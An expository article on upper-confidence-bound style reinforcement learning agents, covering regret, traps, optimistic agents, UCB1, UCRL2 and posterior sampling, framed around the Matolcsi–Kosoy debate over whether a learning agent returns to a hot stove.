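# Upper-confidence-bound style agents: what following a plausible hypothesis makes them do

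## The agent, its unknown environment and the hot stove

An upper-confidence-bound style agent is a learning program that chooses, from a set of possible descriptions of its environment, one that fits what it has observed so far. It acts in whatever way would be best if that description were true, and after a while it chooses again. Such agents are studied in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn by acting and receiving a score. In 2023 David Matolcsi and Vanessa Kosoy argued about whether a learning agent might return to an action that had hurt it every time, using touching a hot stove as the example.

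### Actions, observations and policies

At each time step, the agent takes an action from a finite list and receives an observation from another finite list. The history is the record of all actions and observations up to a given step. In *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb (2025) gives the example of a bird in front of three levers. Stepping on a lever is an action, and the observation is either falling seeds or nothing.

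Formally, the environment is a function that takes a history and a new action and returns a probability for each possible observation. In the simplest case, called a bandit after the slot machine, the history makes no difference and each lever has its own fixed chance of giving seeds. The definition also allows the history to matter. One of Gelb's examples is a lever that always gives seeds if the bird did not step on it last time, and gives them half the time otherwise. An action's effect could also appear only a thousand steps later.

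A hypothesis is a candidate for the environment, a function of the same kind that may or may not match the true one. All the hypotheses the agent can consider make up its hypothesis class. If the bird's class contains only bandits, it excludes the environment where the lever gives less on repeated visits, so the bird will never arrive at the right description, however many times it steps on the levers.

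A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history. "Always lever 3" is a policy. Another, also from Gelb, is to toss a coin between levers 1 and 2 at the start, and from then on take the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and a random one otherwise. Because a policy covers every possible history, it already includes any learning the agent does, such as moving towards the better lever as the record grows.

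### Loss, discounting and regret

The agent's score at each step is its loss, here a number between 0 and 1, which the agent is built to keep low. (Reward is the loss with its sign reversed.) For the bird, seeds could mean a loss of 0 and no seeds a loss of 1. The loss depends only on the history of actions and observations. A commenter under Gelb's post objected that this restriction probably excludes most humans, who still care about their children when blindfolded.

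Unless stated otherwise, a harmful action here is one that is bad by the agent's own reward. Touching the stove is harmful because the burn increases the agent's loss. An action that ruins a bystander without changing the agent's reward is not harmful in this sense, so an argument that the agent will avoid harmful actions doesn't show that it will avoid ruining bystanders.

To compare whole lifetimes one has to add up the losses, and over an infinite lifetime the plain sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount, that is, to give later steps less weight. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for the losses at successive steps, the total loss is

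L(γ) = (1 − γ) · (ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + γ³ℓ₃ + …)

The factor (1 − γ) keeps the total between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. The first hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight for an agent with γ = 0.99 but about 1% for one with γ = 0.9999, so a hundred steps of exploration would take up most of what matters to the first agent and almost nothing for the second. Gelb describes an impatient agent as a famished bird that steps on whichever lever looks best now and may stay on a poor one forever.

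An optimal policy for an environment is one with the lowest expected total loss there. With finite lists of actions and observations, at least one always exists, but there may be several. If levers 1 and 2 are equally likely to give seeds and lever 3 is worse, then every way of switching between 1 and 2 is optimal. This matters later because an agent that follows "the" optimal policy of a hypothesis may be following any of many optimal policies, some of which can look odd.

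Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the optimum. For a policy π in an environment e,

Regret(π, e, γ) = E[L(γ) under π in e] − min over all policies π′ of E[L(γ) under π′ in e]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose the three levers give seeds with chances 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The best the bird can do is an expected loss of 0.2. A bird that always takes lever 2 expects 0.5, so its regret is 0.3, and patience doesn't help it. A bird that takes lever 2 for a hundred steps and lever 1 ever after has regret 0.3 · (1 − γ¹⁰⁰). That comes to about 0.19 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.003 at γ = 0.9999.

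### What an agent can learn, and what a trap does

Low regret in one particular environment is easy to get. "Always lever 1" has no regret at all wherever lever 1 happens to be best. What a designer wants is a policy that does well in whichever member of the hypothesis class turns out to be the true one, and the theory asks for this in the limit of great patience. A hypothesis class H is learnable if there is a family of policies, one policy π(γ) for each discount rate, such that for every environment e in H

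Regret(π(γ), e, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The policy may change with γ, since an agent with a longer effective life can afford to explore for longer.

Matolcsi's *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) explains why one policy should be able to manage this in many environments at once. The agent explores for a while. If its observations are much more probable in environment e than in environment f, it starts acting in ways that suit e and gives less attention to f. This reduces its expected performance in f only slightly, because the observations that lead it to neglect f would hardly ever occur there. The agent can do this by updating a prior (a starting set of probabilities over the hypotheses) by Bayes' rule, but there are other ways.

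Every class of bandits is learnable. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss and tries the others less and less often, but without ever stopping. Each average then settles near its true value, while the trials' contribution to the agent's average loss shrinks to zero. The same holds for a much broader class of environments, those with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no mistake made in a short time causes too much loss in any of its environments.

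Some classes of environments are not learnable, as an example with two buttons shows. In the first environment, pressing the left button on the first step takes the agent to Heaven, where the loss is 0 forever, and pressing the right one takes it to Hell, where the loss is 1 forever. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. (Gelb takes the first environment from Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.) Each environment on its own is trivial, with an optimal loss of 0. If a policy presses left first with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p in the first environment, so its regret there is 1 − p. In the second, its regret is p. The two regrets add up to 1 for every p and every γ, so at least one of them is always 1/2 or more. Since they can't both go to zero, a class that contains both environments is not learnable.

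A prior doesn't remove this risk either. If the prior gives probability 0.4 to the first environment and 0.6 to the second, the policy with the lowest expected loss presses right, and the agent still has a 40% chance of ending up in Hell. After one step it knows which environment it is in, but it can no longer use that knowledge.

Hell is a trap, an action or state whose bad consequences the agent cannot undo. In Gelb's definition, a trap is a state that keeps the regret above some fixed positive amount however patient the agent is. Permanence matters more than severity. If the agent could leave Hell after a million steps and choose again, pressing the wrong button would add at most 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to its regret, plus whatever the next choice adds, and that first term goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient (γ → 1). Most guarantees in this field therefore assume that no hypothesis in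 the class contains a trap. Real environments do contain traps, such as death, and learning theory has no settled account of what an agent should do about them.

### The algorithm in outline

The agents at issue all run some version of this loop:

1. Start with a hypothesis class and an empty history.
2. Set aside every hypothesis that fits the history too badly, by some stated test. What remains is the plausible set.
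3. Choose one hypothesis from the plausible set.
4. Work out an optimal policy for that hypothesis and follow it for a stretch of time, an epoch, while recording what happens.
5. When the evidence or a schedule calls for it, end the epoch and go back to step 2.

The name comes from one way of doing step 3. For each option, the agent computes an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB, which is roughly the highest average reward that is still believable given the data so far. The agent takes the option with the highest bound, so it may try an option it knows little about because that option could still turn out to be good. *A Minimalist Bayesian Framework for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes upper confidence bounds as one form of the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is meant to encourage exploration. Kosoy used the name more loosely, for any algorithm that from time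 to time picks a hypothesis that seems plausible and follows its optimal policy. That description doesn't require the hypothesis to be the most promising one.

### Where the stove comes in

The hot stove began as an example in favour of infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In this theory, a hypothesis may leave part of the environment's behaviour open, and the agent prepares for the worst that the hypothesis allows. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced the theory as an answer to a gap in decision theory, namely that the true environment may lie outside everything the agent can consider. That is the normal case, since no agent can hold a full model of a world that is larger than itself and also contains it. Still, people don't need a model of everything else to learn that a hot stove burns, and ideally an agent wouldn't either.

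Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, asked whether the theory achieves this and described a case where it doesn't. An agent has learned that the hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining, the agent has just stubbed its toe, and everything it has no model of is going badly, as it expects under the worst-case assumption. Then the rain stops. The agent takes this as a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so neither a trick nor anything else in its hypothesis class can explain them. The agent has no plan for a situation this improbable, and it touches the stove.

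Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because it requires a lot of luck that none of the agent's hypotheses explains. If one of them explained most of that luck, the agent would treat the small remainder as bait and leave the stove alone.

In the comments under the post, Kosoy first replied that Matolcsi had misread the behaviour. Kosoy argued that the agent might touch the stove to explore hypotheses on which touching it is sometimes good, and that an agent that never explores cannot learn. In Kosoy's view, the stove example was picked to make exploration look stupid. People who played with chemicals may also have looked stupid, but what they did led to fertilisers and medicines.

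Matolcsi was not satisfied. He accepted that every agent has to burn its hand now and then to learn, but his agent had finished exploring. It had seen the stove burn its hand many times, which would normally be enough to keep it away for good. He found it strange that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee about a stove the agent already knew, though he allowed that this might be unavoidable.

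In her second reply, Kosoy conceded that a bound on infra-Bayesian regret does not imply that the agent stays off the stove. But silly policies that no one would write can also meet such a bound. The natural algorithm she had in mind was something like UCB, which has no reason to touch the stove "unless there is some plausible hypothesis according to which it is beneficial". She added the condition that the optimal policy it follows is a reasonable one, which matters because there are several optimal policies.

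If Kosoy is right, the sunshine and the coin in Matolcsi's story could send the agent back to the stove only through a hypothesis that connects them with it, such as one on which touching the stove brings out the sun, and only if the agent's observations have not ruled that hypothesis out. This seems a real improvement on an agent that touches the stove because it has run out of plans, but how much of an improvement depends on what the hypothesis class contains. In a further comment, Kosoy tentatively suggested that the agent may have to touch the stove sometimes after all. With a rich enough prior, there is always some possible way in which touching it does good, so the agent never quite learns that the stove always burns.

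An example from Matolcsi's post shows how hard it is to rule out such hypotheses. He imagines a stove that burns the agent a limited number of times and then turns things to gold. If the limit scales with the agent's lifespan, so that testing the hypothesis takes half a lifetime of burns, the test takes up a large share of the agent's total score however patient the agent is. Matolcsi uses this case to explain why hypotheses may not refer to the discount rate. But a hypothesis that fixes the limit at a thousand burns is allowed. At γ = 0.99999, a thousand burns in a row at full loss lower the agent's total score by about 1%. An agent whose regret goes to zero across a class that includes the golden stove must eventually accept that loss, because otherwise it would miss the gold for the rest of its life in the environment where the gold is real. Up to the thousandth burn, every observation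 fits the golden stove as well as it fits a stove that burns forever.

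## Running the algorithm step by step

The loop leaves the details of each step to the designer, and those details affect how often an agent burns its hand on something like the golden stove. They are easiest to see in environments without chance, where a single wrong prediction rules out a hypothesis.

### A finite list of deterministic environments

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, described an agent for this case. Its hypothesis class is a finite list of deterministic environments, meaning that the history and the next action together fix the next observation and reward. The true environment is on the list, though the agent doesn't know which entry it is. The agent does the following:

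1. For every hypothesis still on the list, work out the highest discounted reward that any policy could earn from now on if that hypothesis were true. Call this figure the hypothesis's promise.
2. Pick the hypothesis with the highest promise (the earliest on the list if several tie) and follow its optimal policy.
3. After each observation, cross out every hypothesis that predicted a different one, including those the agent isn't following.
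4. Stay with the policy until its own hypothesis drops off the list, then return to step 1.

Suppose that keeping away from the stove earns 0.5 per step, a burn earns 0 and gold earns 1. The list has three entries: a plain stove that always burns, the golden stove with its limit of a thousand burns, and an "instant gold" stove that gives gold from the first touch. With γ = 0.99999, and total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1 as before, the highest possible total reward is 1 with instant gold, 0.99 with the golden stove and 0.5 with the plain stove.

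If the plain stove is the true environment, the agent touches it, burns its hand and crosses out the instant gold hypothesis. It then follows the golden stove hypothesis through another 999 burns, all of which fit, until the 1,001st burn refutes it. After that, the agent never touches the stove again. With γ = 0.999, the agent stops after one burn, because gold 999 burns away is worth only 0.37 to it. The golden stove hypothesis then stays on the list forever but doesn't affect what the agent does.

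This agent provably ends up acting optimally. The list of hypotheses is finite and every refutation shortens it, so the refutations must eventually stop. After the last one, the agent follows a hypothesis that makes no wrong prediction along the path the agent takes, so it receives the predicted reward. No hypothesis on the list predicted a higher reward, and the true environment is on the list, so no policy could have earned more. The hypothesis may still be false about actions the agent never tries.

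The argument also requires that the chosen hypothesis keep predicting the highest achievable return until an observation refutes it. Suppose a rival predicted a higher return at some later time. The two hypotheses agree on all rewards up to then, so the rival would also have predicted a higher return at the start, for a policy that takes the same actions up to that time and then follows the rival's plan. The agent would therefore have picked the rival initially. This step relies on a constant discount rate, under which an agent has no reason to change a plan just because time has passed.

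### How many errors the agent can make

The same reasoning gives a finite bound. Call a step an error if the agent's behaviour from that step on is worth more than ε less than the best policy from there. The number of errors is then at most

(N − 1) · ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of hypotheses on the list. The 2012 paper had N in place of N − 1. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, gave the tighter form, which works because the true environment never drops off the list.

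Let ℓ = ln ε / ln γ, the number of steps after which the total remaining reward is worth at most ε. If the current hypothesis makes no wrong prediction in the next ℓ steps, the agent collects all the reward predicted for those steps and can fall short by at most ε. An error can therefore occur only in the ℓ steps before a refutation. There are at most N − 1 refutations, and ℓ is at most ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ), which gives the bound.

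At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this allows about 460 errors for each false hypothesis, or 460,000 for a list of a thousand. Not every burn counts as an error. In the stove example with γ = 0.99999, the agent burns its hand 1,001 times but loses about 0.005 of its total reward, so at ε = 0.01 none of those burns is an error. The bound also compares the agent only with the best it can still do after what has already happened, so, as Sunehag and Hutter point out, an agent that destroys itself acts optimally from then on.

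The factor N − 1 is the best possible for arbitrary lists, but it becomes large because lists of complete environments get long very quickly. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build environments out of *laws*, each of which predicts only some features of the next observation. If an observation has ten yes-or-no features that never change, there are 1,024 possible environments but only 20 laws, such as "feature 3 is always yes". A wrong prediction eliminates a law and every environment that contains it. A complete environment needs ten laws, so the factor falls from 1,023 to 20 − 10 = 10. With γ and ε as before, this lowers the bound from about 471,000 errors to about 4,600.

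### Conservative and liberal agents

Sunehag and Hutter call the agent above *conservative* because it keeps its hypothesis for as long as it can. A *liberal* agent chooses the most optimistic hypothesis again at every step and may change its plan when it does. In deterministic environments, the two agents can differ only when hypotheses tie, because otherwise the chosen hypothesis remains the most optimistic until an observation refutes it.

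With a tie, the liberal agent may start on one plan, drop it for the other and come back. It can't do this forever, because after each step without reward, either the highest promise has grown by a factor of 1/γ or a hypothesis has been refuted, and no promise can exceed 1. In an appendix to the 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter prove that the liberal agent also eventually acts optimally. They extend the error bound to it by treating the patchwork of hypotheses that the agent has followed as one extra hypothesis. An observation refutes the patchwork exactly when it refutes the hypothesis the agent is following at the time, so the extra hypothesis adds no refutations to the count.

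### A test for random environments

Crossing out hypotheses on contradiction stops working once chance comes in. A hypothesis on which lever 1 gives seeds 80% of the time assigns some positive probability to every finite record, even to a thousand steps without a single seed. Sunehag and Hutter therefore compare hypotheses by their likelihood, the probability that each gives to the observations so far, given the agent's actions. A hypothesis ν stays in the plausible set as long as

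likelihood of ν / highest likelihood in the class > z

for a threshold z between 0 and 1 that the designer sets in advance.

Suppose one hypothesis gives the lever an 80% chance of seeds, another gives it 50%, and seeds actually fall every second time. Each pair of one success and one failure has probability 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16 under the 80% hypothesis and 0.25 under the 50% hypothesis, so the ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks by a factor of 0.64 with every pair. With z = 0.01, the 80% hypothesis drops out after 22 steps.

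The test can also discard the true hypothesis through a run of bad luck, and a discarded hypothesis doesn't come back. An inequality due to Joseph Doob implies that the probability that a given false hypothesis ever gets a likelihood 1/z times that of the true environment is at most z. The risk of ever losing the true hypothesis is therefore at most z(N − 1) over all N − 1 false ones. For a thousand hypotheses, this bound guarantees nothing at z = 0.01, and keeping it under 5% requires a z of about 0.00005. The 80% hypothesis in the example then survives for 46 steps. Lowering z therefore gives false hypotheses more time to guide the agent, including those that lead it to harmful actions.

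If the true environment stays in the set, the agent gets within any chosen ε of optimal behaviour after some finite time and remains there. Every false hypothesis either drops out of the set or comes to make the same predictions as the true one along the path the agent takes. The agent has to be liberal, because a hypothesis can remain plausible after the reward it predicts has fallen. For example, if a hypothesis gives a lottery ticket a one-in-two chance of winning and the ticket loses, the hypothesis is as plausible as before but no longer predicts any winnings.

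Sunehag and Hutter prove no general bound on the number of errors in random environments. For an agent that cares only about the next reward (γ = 0), they prove a bound that grows roughly as N/ε² and holds with high probability. This agent uses a different test, which looks only at rewards. Whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree strongly about the reward of the action the agent is taking, some of them must be wrong. The agent keeps a tally and rules out a hypothesis that has been wrong too often. Sunehag and Hutter conjecture that a similar bound holds for agents that also care about later rewards.

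Both agents start with a finite list of hypotheses. For an infinite list, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent start with a few hypotheses and add the next whenever the number of steps with serious disagreement among the current ones has stayed under a set limit. A new hypothesis can have the highest promise and set off another round of exploration. An agent that settled its views on stoves long ago might therefore go back to one only because its list got longer.

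### Why follow the highest promise

A more familiar approach is to weight every hypothesis by its probability and choose the policy with the best average result. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate the difference with six positions in a row. The agent starts at position 1, where the reward is 0, and can step left or right. The reward is −1 per step at positions 2 to 5. At position 6, it is +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other.

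With γ = 0.9, walking to position 6 and staying there is worth 0.31 if the reward is good. If it is bad, the agent has to walk back and loses 0.61 on the trip. At even odds the trip has negative expected value, so the averaging agent stays at position 1 forever, even when position 6 is good. The optimist makes the trip, loses 0.61 once if the environment is bad, and ends up acting optimally in both environments.

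Optimism is also different from curiosity. Suppose the agent knows that one option gives a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another gives between 0.7 and 0.8. Some algorithms have phases of pure exploration in which they pick whatever is most uncertain, so they would try the first option. An optimistic agent would not, because that option's best case is worse than the other's worst case. It would, however, choose a third option that gives between 0.2 and 0.85. In Sunehag and Hutter's words, optimistic agents investigate whether a policy is as good as it might be "but not whether something is bad or very bad". Such an agent will not touch the stove merely to learn how badly it burns, and Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi depends on this.

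The same property can make learning slower. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) mentions a type of bandit in which the most efficient way to learn is to take an action that is clearly not the best, because its outcome gives information about the other actions. Optimistic agents do not take that action, which is an advantage if it is harmful, like touching a hot stove.

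### UCB1, or optimism about noisy levers

The hypotheses so far came in a list. With noisy rewards it is more natural to let the unknown averages take any value and to keep a range for each. UCB1, one of the UCB algorithms that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, does this for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. After trying every action once, it takes the action with the highest index at each step t, where the index is

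average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and n is the number of times the agent has taken that action.

The rule doesn't mention hypotheses, but it amounts to following the most favourable plausible one. Let the plausible set contain every bandit in which each action's true average lies within √(2 ln t / n) of the observed one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, an observed average based on n trials is too low by more than this margin with probability at most 1/t⁴. In any bandit the optimal policy is to keep taking the action with the highest true average, so that average is what the hypothesis promises. To find the highest promise in the set, push every action's average to the top of its range and see which top is highest. The top of the range is the index, so the optimistic agent and UCB1 take the same action.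 (An index can exceed 1, which no true average can. If one cuts the ranges off at 1, several actions may tie early on, and UCB1 is then one way of breaking the tie.)

The bird with three levers might have this record after a thousand steps:

| Lever | Times taken | Average reward | Margin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

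The bird steps on lever 2 next, although lever 1 has done much better. After five failures in a row, lever 2's index falls below lever 1's, and the bird goes back to lever 1. It will eventually try lever 2 again, because ln t keeps growing while n stays the same for a lever that isn't being used.

### UCRL2, where actions lead somewhere

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model for environments where an action affects what the agent can do next. It has S states and A actions, and the current state and action alone determine the average reward and the probability of each next state. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) extends the idea behind UCB1 to MDPs with the UCRL2 algorithm. The agent knows S and A and can see which state it is in, but it has to learn the rewards and the transition probabilities.

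At the start of each epoch, UCRL2 counts how often the agent has taken each action a in each state s so far. Call this count N(s,a), or 1 if the agent has never tried the pair. It also computes the average reward and the share of times that each next state followed. An MDP is plausible if, for every pair, its average reward differs from the observed one by at most

√( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2 N(s,a)) )

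and its transition probabilities differ from the observed shares, summed over all next states, by at most

√( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / N(s,a) )

Here t is the current step and δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. The two margins are wide enough that the true MDP lies outside the plausible set at step t with probability at most δ/(15t⁶).

The confidence sets are very wide. Two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so the margin for transitions excludes nothing while it is above 2. With ten states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, an agent at step one million must have tried a state-action pair about 690 times before the set rules out any distribution over next states. Until then, the action leads straight to the best state in at least one plausible MDP.

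The agent next finds the plausible MDP with the highest promise, which here means the highest long-run average reward, along with its optimal policy. There are infinitely many candidates, so Jaksch and colleagues pretend that the agent chooses, together with each action, where within the margins the action leads. This turns the whole plausible set into one large MDP, which a variant of value iteration can solve. Value iteration, the usual method for computing optimal policies, works out the best total reward for one step, then for two steps, and so on. In each round, the variant shifts as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

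The agent then follows the resulting policy. The epoch ends when the agent is in a state where it has taken the prescribed action as many times during the epoch as in all earlier epochs combined. No count can more than double within an epoch. After T steps there have been at most about SA · log₂(8T/(SA)) epochs. With ten states and ten actions, that is at most about 1,630 epochs in the first million steps.

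### The diameter and the regret bound

Jaksch and colleagues measure regret without discounting, as T times the best possible long-run average reward minus the reward that the agent has collected in T steps. Their bound uses the *diameter* D of the MDP. For any two states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. D is the number of steps this takes for the worst pair. A corridor of ten rooms in which every move succeeds has a diameter of 9, and if moves succeed only half the time, it has a diameter of 18. If there is a state the agent can't leave, D is infinite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after any number of steps T > 1 is at most

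34 · D · S · √( A · T · ln(T/δ) )

Since this grows little faster than √T, the average regret per step goes to zero. The agent doesn't need to know D in advance, as *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes.

The proof resembles the one for deterministic lists. As long as the true MDP is plausible, the policy's predicted reward is at least as high as the true optimum, apart from a small computational error, so the regret can't be much more than the gap between the predicted reward and the reward the agent earns. That gap comes from errors about rewards and transitions. When an error about transitions puts the agent in a worse state than expected, the agent loses at most D in reward, because it could get from the worse state to the better one in D steps on average, losing at most 1 per step. The errors shrink like 1/√N(s,a) as the counts grow. Summed over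 all visits, they are of order √(SAT), and the doubling rule keeps the counts from becoming badly out of date during an epoch.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. For S and A of at least 10, and D and T not too small, there is always an MDP in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT). In practice, the two bounds can be far apart. With S = A = 10, D = 20 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound exceeds T for roughly the first 12 billion steps, so it guarantees nothing during that time. The lower bound at that point is about 73,000. The theorem is therefore informative about how regret grows, but it is little help in predicting how many bad steps a particular agent will take.

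Later work has narrowed the gap without changing the basic algorithm. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, use confidence sets that tighten when the observed outcomes vary little. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound is √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, which is within a factor of √Γ of the lower bound. UCRL3, from *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses a separate confidence interval for each transition probability, and its bound replaces part of the dependence on D with a local diameter for each state. Tighter sets also matter for harmful actions, because they contain fewer far-fetched MDPs in which such an action yields high reward.

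### Posterior sampling

An agent can draw its hypothesis at random instead of choosing the one under which it could earn the most reward. Posterior sampling starts with a prior over the hypothesis class, updates it by Bayes' rule, draws one hypothesis according to the current probabilities, and follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for an epoch. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) presents it alongside the optimistic algorithm, and the two differ only in how they choose a hypothesis and when they end an epoch.

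The sampling agent needs no threshold between plausible and implausible hypotheses. If the golden stove has a probability of one in a thousand, the agent follows that hypothesis in about one epoch out of a thousand. The optimist follows it immediately and continues until it is refuted, provided that it passes the plausibility test and no other hypothesis that passes predicts a higher reward. But the sampler's restraint depends on a good prior, since the first thousand burns don't change the odds between the golden stove and the plain one.

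The usual guarantee for posterior sampling also has a different basis. An optimistic agent can rely on its promised value being at least as high as the true optimum, but posterior sampling may draw a hypothesis with a lower value. However, if the prior correctly describes how likely each environment is to be the true one, the drawn hypothesis and the true environment have the same distribution given the data. The promised value therefore equals the true optimum on average, and the rest of the regret proof still works. The resulting bound is on regret averaged over the prior, whereas UCRL2's bound holds for every MDP of finite diameter.

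There is some dispute over whether optimism or sampling works better. Leike and colleagues cite an argument by Osband and Van Roy that sampling wins in MDPs because of the shape of the optimist's confidence sets. UCRL2 keeps a separate margin for each state-action pair, so the MDP it picks can be at the favourable end of every margin at once, which is very unlikely to be true of the real one. Leike and colleagues reply that the fault may be in how people usually compute the sets, not in optimism itself. That seems right, at least for a finite list of hypotheses with a likelihood test, where each hypothesis is tested against the whole record.

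### What the policy costs to compute

For a list of N hypotheses, an optimist solves N planning problems each time it chooses one, because it compares the best value achievable under each, while a sampler solves only one. Both update N likelihoods after every observation. In an MDP, the difference in planning mostly disappears. A round of UCRL2's value iteration takes on the order of S²A operations for S states and A actions (ten million for a thousand states and ten actions), about as many as a round of the ordinary value iteration a sampler would use on the MDP it has drawn. The sampler also has to keep a distribution over MDPs, but with a convenient prior this takes little more than keeping counts.

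Planning is much harder for any agent in environments that depend on the whole history. With γ = 0.99999, an agent has to look about 100,000 steps ahead. Sunehag and Hutter discuss MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that plans by simulating possible futures, and call simulations of that length completely infeasible. The program looked only as far as the end of the current game. An agent with such a short horizon tends to get stuck with a poor policy because the benefits of exploring lie beyond it, so the program's designers had to add random moves to compensate. In environments like these, claims about what an agent does when it follows an *optimal* policy therefore describe an agent that nobody can run exactly.

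### When to choose again

UCB1 chooses a lever again at every step, which does no harm because every lever is always within reach. When an agent has to travel, choosing again at every step can ruin its exploration. Suppose a sampling agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a treasure at one end, ten steps away, and considers both ends equally probable. If it draws one end and walks there, after ten steps it knows which end has the treasure. If it draws again at every step, it wanders back and forth and takes 100 steps on average to reach an end. With the ends 100 steps away, the two approaches take 100 steps and an average of 10,000 steps.

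Leike and colleagues therefore have their sampling agent keep each hypothesis for an *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which all later reward counts for at most a fraction ε of the total. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 459 steps. They let ε shrink over time, so the epochs get longer. With this rule, the agent's expected shortfall from optimal behaviour goes to zero in every environment of the class, even if the class is countably infinite and its environments depend on the whole history. They note that an agent must in general explore for stretches of this length infinitely often to become optimal in every environment. An earlier proposal by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun drew a new hypothesis at every step, but their proof required a finite class and strong extra assumptions.

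Some environments restart after a fixed number of steps, as a game does, so the designer doesn't have to decide when to switch policies. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents UCRL in this form, with the agent building a new plausible set at the start of each round and following one policy until the round ends. Without such resets, Osband and Van Roy see problems with any fixed epoch length. The agent may never see what a good policy can do if epochs are too short, and it ignores data it already has if they are too long. Each switch may also add some regret, so switching at regular intervals forever could make regret grow in proportion to time.

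The doubling rule limits the regret from changing policies. In the proof for UCRL2, each change adds at most D to the regret, since the agent may be in the wrong state for its new policy. At D = 20, the 1,630 possible epochs in the first million steps add at most 33,000. If the agent changed its policy at every step, the same calculation would give a bound of 20 million, more than the total reward available.

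In 2015, Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and Csaba Szepesvári published a regret bound for an agent that roughly combines posterior sampling with the doubling rule. Osband and Van Roy found a mistake in the proof. The optimal value under the drawn hypothesis equals the true optimal value on average over draws, but not on average over time steps if the length of an epoch depends on what happens in it.

The counterexample has one state and one action, which gives a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, with equal probability. An epoch ends when the agent receives a nonzero reward, or after 1,000 steps if it receives none. If the true reward is 1 and the agent has drawn 0, it discovers the error after one step. If the true reward is 0 and the agent has drawn 1, it keeps the wrong hypothesis for all 1,000 steps. Each case has a probability of one in four, but the second error lasts much longer,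 so the two don't cancel. Over the first 1,000 steps, the total reward predicted by the agent's draws exceeds the best possible total by almost 250 on average.

The bound might still be true, and Osband and Van Roy suggested treating it as a conjecture. Sampling agents with epochs of this kind seemed to do well in experiments anyway. For practical use, Osband and Van Roy recommended setting the epoch length to a natural period in the problem, if there is one, such as a day for a power plant, or to about 1/(1 − γ) steps for an agent with discount factor γ.

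## Checking whether the agent will take a harmful action

Kosoy's reply to Matolcsi concerns a single decision, whether the agent touches the stove after a given history. Once the algorithm is spelled out, the reply can be stated as a proposition with a very short proof.

Let h be the history so far, and suppose the agent chooses a hypothesis at this point. For each plausible hypothesis ν, let π(ν) be the optimal policy that the agent would follow if it chose ν. The proposition is then:

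*If none of the policies π(ν) takes action a after h, the agent does not take a after h.*

The agent's next action will not be a, because that action comes from π(ν) for some plausible ν, and none of these policies takes a.

A designer can use this as a test by ruling out the implausible hypotheses, planning from h under each of the others, and checking whether any plan starts with a. The proof doesn't require the true environment to be in the hypothesis class, so the test also works for an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong.

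If an action passes the test, the agent won't take it, but the agent may also avoid an action that fails. In the earlier table for the bird with three levers, lever 3 could be worth up to 0.89 and lever 1 as little as 0.68, so lever 3 is the best on some plausible hypothesis and fails the test. UCB1 still takes lever 2, whose index is 0.98. For an optimist, only the hypothesis with the highest promise needs to be tested. A posterior sampler that draws at every step takes action a with probability equal to the total probability of the hypotheses whose followed policy takes a.

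The test is useful only if the plausible set is reasonably small. In the earlier UCRL2 example, the set ruled out no claim about where an action leads until the agent had tried that action about 690 times, so hardly any action would pass the test before then.

### Which optimal policy the agent follows

A hypothesis may have several optimal policies, only some of which involve touching the stove, so the proposition refers to the one the agent *would follow*. Sunehag and Hutter break ties between hypotheses by their order on the list, but don't say how the agent should choose among one hypothesis's optimal policies. A designer worried about a particular action can put it last in a fixed tie-breaking order, so that the agent takes it only when it is strictly better than every other action.

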